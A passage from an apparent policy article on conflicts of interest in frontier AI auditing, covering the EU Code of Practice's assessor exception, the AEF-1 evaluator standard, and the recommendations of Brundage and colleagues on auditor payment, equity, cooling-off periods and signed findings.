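The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses the separate question of whether a developer needs an outside evaluator at all. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign and comply are presumed to obey the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, at least if they can find qualified assessors. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026.

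The exception is understandable, because a developer can't hire a qualified assessor if there are none. It also creates a loophole, because the developer does the searching. A developer that offered a low fee, two weeks' notice and little access might truthfully report that no qualified assessor was available. A public list of the assessors it approached and the terms it offered them would make the loophole harder to exploit.

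AEF-1, the standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, comes from the evaluators themselves. It bars payment that depends on the results but otherwise relies largely on disclosure, requiring evaluators to report possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. Evaluators who adopt it together can refuse bad terms without fearing that another member will accept them. But the standard is voluntary and applies to evaluators, so developers still choose who evaluates them and can hire someone outside the group.

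### What *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends

Brundage and colleagues go further than these rules. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know the practical problems well and would also gain from a larger market for audits.

They consider a ban on contingent fees insufficient and want the field to make progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that avoid direct dependence on the audited company. The options they list include payment by insurers, regulators, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes fields such as medicine, and levies on the whole industry. They consider the evidence too limited to choose between these options, so they recommend research. This is honest, but the usual arrangement may be hard to change later if the field keeps growing in the meantime. In November 2026, OpenAI still selected the assessors for its first embedded assessments.

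In the meantime, auditors should avoid depending on one client for a large share of their revenue. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit on that share may need to be higher in AI than the 10% or 15% used in other fields. They also want auditors to keep audits strictly separate from consulting.

Brundage and colleagues recommend more lenient rules on shares than Apollo's. They say a lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the audited company and should disclose indirect holdings, such as those through an index fund. Other members of the team may hold equity if they disclose it. Brundage and colleagues fear that a complete ban would leave too few auditors, but Apollo has adopted one, which suggests that it is workable for at least some evaluators. Disclosure also does little to remove a bias that the shareholder doesn't notice.

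Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move from a developer to an auditor and for those who move the other way. AB 1405 covers only the first kind of move. Where a long wait would be too restrictive, they would let a recent employee join an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task.

They acknowledge that a lead auditor without conflicts could then be a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. They suggest having lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial audit. A signature makes one person answerable for the report, but readers would also need to know who wrote each part and which of them still owned shares in the developer.
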